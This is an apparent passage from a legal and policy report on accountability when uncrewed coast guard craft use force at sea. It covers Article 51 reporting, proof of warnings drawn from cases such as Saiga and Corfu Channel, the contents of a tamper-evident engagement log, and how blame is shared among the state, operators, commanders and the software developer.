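A coast guard that shoots out a smuggler's engine has nothing to report to the UN Security Council under Article 51, because its state is not claiming self-defence against an armed attack. A state that does claim self-defence must report it, and in *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice held that a missing report could be evidence that the state had not itself believed it was acting in self-defence. The report should also match the craft's records. A government will have trouble explaining why it logged "customs enforcement" at the time and told the Council a week later that it had faced an armed attack.

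The UN Basic Principles require police to report any death or injury they cause with firearms, get help to the injured and inform their relatives. They also call for an independent review in cases of death or serious injury. For an uncrewed craft, the investigators should be independent of the developer as well as of the patrol's commanders. They should first preserve the exact software and settings. They can then replay the recorded radar and video through the same software to see whether it gives the same result.

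Investigators can publish early findings before the full report. Two days after the F-16 crash, Central Command said that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). It called this a preliminary assessment and said a full investigation was under way. That was commendably quick, although a military may be slower to admit a mistake when the victims are foreign fishermen.

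If the shooting was unlawful, the state owes full reparation, which can include an apology as well as money. The *I'm Alone* commissioners recommended both. A state can also pay when it considers the shooting justified, as the US Navy did after the *Rappahannock* shooting. An early payment for medical care or a lost boat helps people who can't wait years for a judgment.

### Proving that the warning was given

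In *Saiga*, Guinea said its officers had signalled to the tanker, but the crew denied it. The hearing exhibits ITLOS listed included photographs, charts of the vessels' claimed tracks and a handwritten text presented as the Guinean mission leader's report, but no recording of a siren or radio call. The judges found that Guinea's evidence "does not support its claim".

The Tribunal's vice-president, Rüdiger Wolfrum, objected to the majority's reasoning. Normally the party that asserts a fact must prove it. Guinea asserted that it had signalled, but Saint Vincent had brought the case and asserted that the arrest was unlawful. In *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Wolfrum*, he wrote that the majority should have explained why the burden of proving the signals "remained with Guinea". He also complained that the judgment never stated how convincing the evidence had to be, and he favoured a standard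 close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Relying on that objection would be unwise. The patrol controls the cameras and recorders, while the crew of a small boat may have no record. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on inference when another state's exclusive control of its territory prevented the first from getting direct proof. A court might reason similarly about a log that only the coast guard holds, particularly if the coast guard refuses to produce it.

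The drafter should therefore assume that the patrol will have to prove every warning. The record must hold the following:

| What the record must hold | A dispute that such a record could help settle |
|---|---|
| Time and position, with the likely error in each | When the Kerch Strait encounter became a military activity |
| Every signal sent: its words, language, channel, volume and the distance to the boat | Whether Guinea's officers signalled to the *Saiga* |
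| All radio traffic received, with unedited radar, video and sound | Whether anyone aboard the *Settebello* answered |
| The boat's course and speed, and any response, even one the software ignored | Whether the *Bright Future* turned for the frigate |
| The legal basis, and each request, approval, refusal and waiver, with names, reasons and times | Whether the *Rappahannock*'s gunner fired before the order |
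| What the operator's screen displayed, and how old the picture was | Whether the operator could have seen a boat slowing |
| The software version, the settings and every decision by the monitor, including blocked shots | Whether the software or a person made the mistake |
| Each round's aim point and, if known, where it landed | Whether a warning shot was aimed to miss |
| Injuries, rescue efforts and calls for help | Whether the patrol met its duty to rescue |

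Storing all this costs little, since one camera recording at ten megabits a second produces about 162 gigabytes in a 36-hour patrol. The service should also keep the records of encounters that ended peacefully, because investigators need to know how an operator or a software version usually behaves. It should keep records of any use of force for well over a decade, because legal proceedings can be slow. The hearing on the merits of the Kerch Strait case opened eight years after the shooting.

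The other side will suspect that the service has edited the log, so the software can add a hash to each entry. A hash is a short code calculated here from the entry and the code before it. If someone later changes an entry, the codes from that point on no longer match. Somebody outside the service should hold copies of the codes, because the service could otherwise hide a change by recalculating them. The craft also needs a recorder that floats free if the craft sinks. Video of how the warned vessel's crew reacted may be the most valuable part of the record, since it is often the best evidence of whether they noticed the warning.

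### Who answers for a wrongful shot

The state is the first party responsible for force used by its craft. Under the general law of state responsibility, the actions of a navy or coast guard count as acts of the state, even if an officer disobeyed instructions. The state chose to send the craft out, so it can't avoid liability by blaming the software.

Deciding which person is to blame is harder. Drinkall describes a common worry about a "responsibility gap", in which people and machines share a decision in a way that obscures who is responsible. An authority table narrows the gap by naming an operator and a commander for each shot, but it doesn't establish what either should have known.

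Suppose the monitor had failed to block the shot at second 105 in the earlier example, and the shot had killed someone in the slowing boat. The operator would be to blame if the screen clearly showed the boat slowing, but probably not if the picture was misleading. The commander would be to blame for approving the shot without asking what the operator could see. In wartime, commanders can also be criminally responsible if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' war crimes and failed to prevent them. An honest mistake by either person may not be a crime, but the state would still owe reparation if the shot was unlawful.

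The developer would be at fault if its programmers had left out the check for compliance that the specification required. If the specification had left out the check, the fault would lie mainly with the officials who wrote and approved the specification, and with the legal reviewer who missed the omission. A developer that noticed the omission and said nothing would share the blame.

Victims may still struggle to sue the developer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the design of military AI, the way states license and contract for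 it, and the role of private companies create new accountability problems.

A service can deal with some of these problems in the purchase contract, which should require the developer to disclose known faults, announce every software change and give investigators the code and test results. Otherwise the coast guard may have a complete log of the shooting and still be unable to find out why the gun unlocked.
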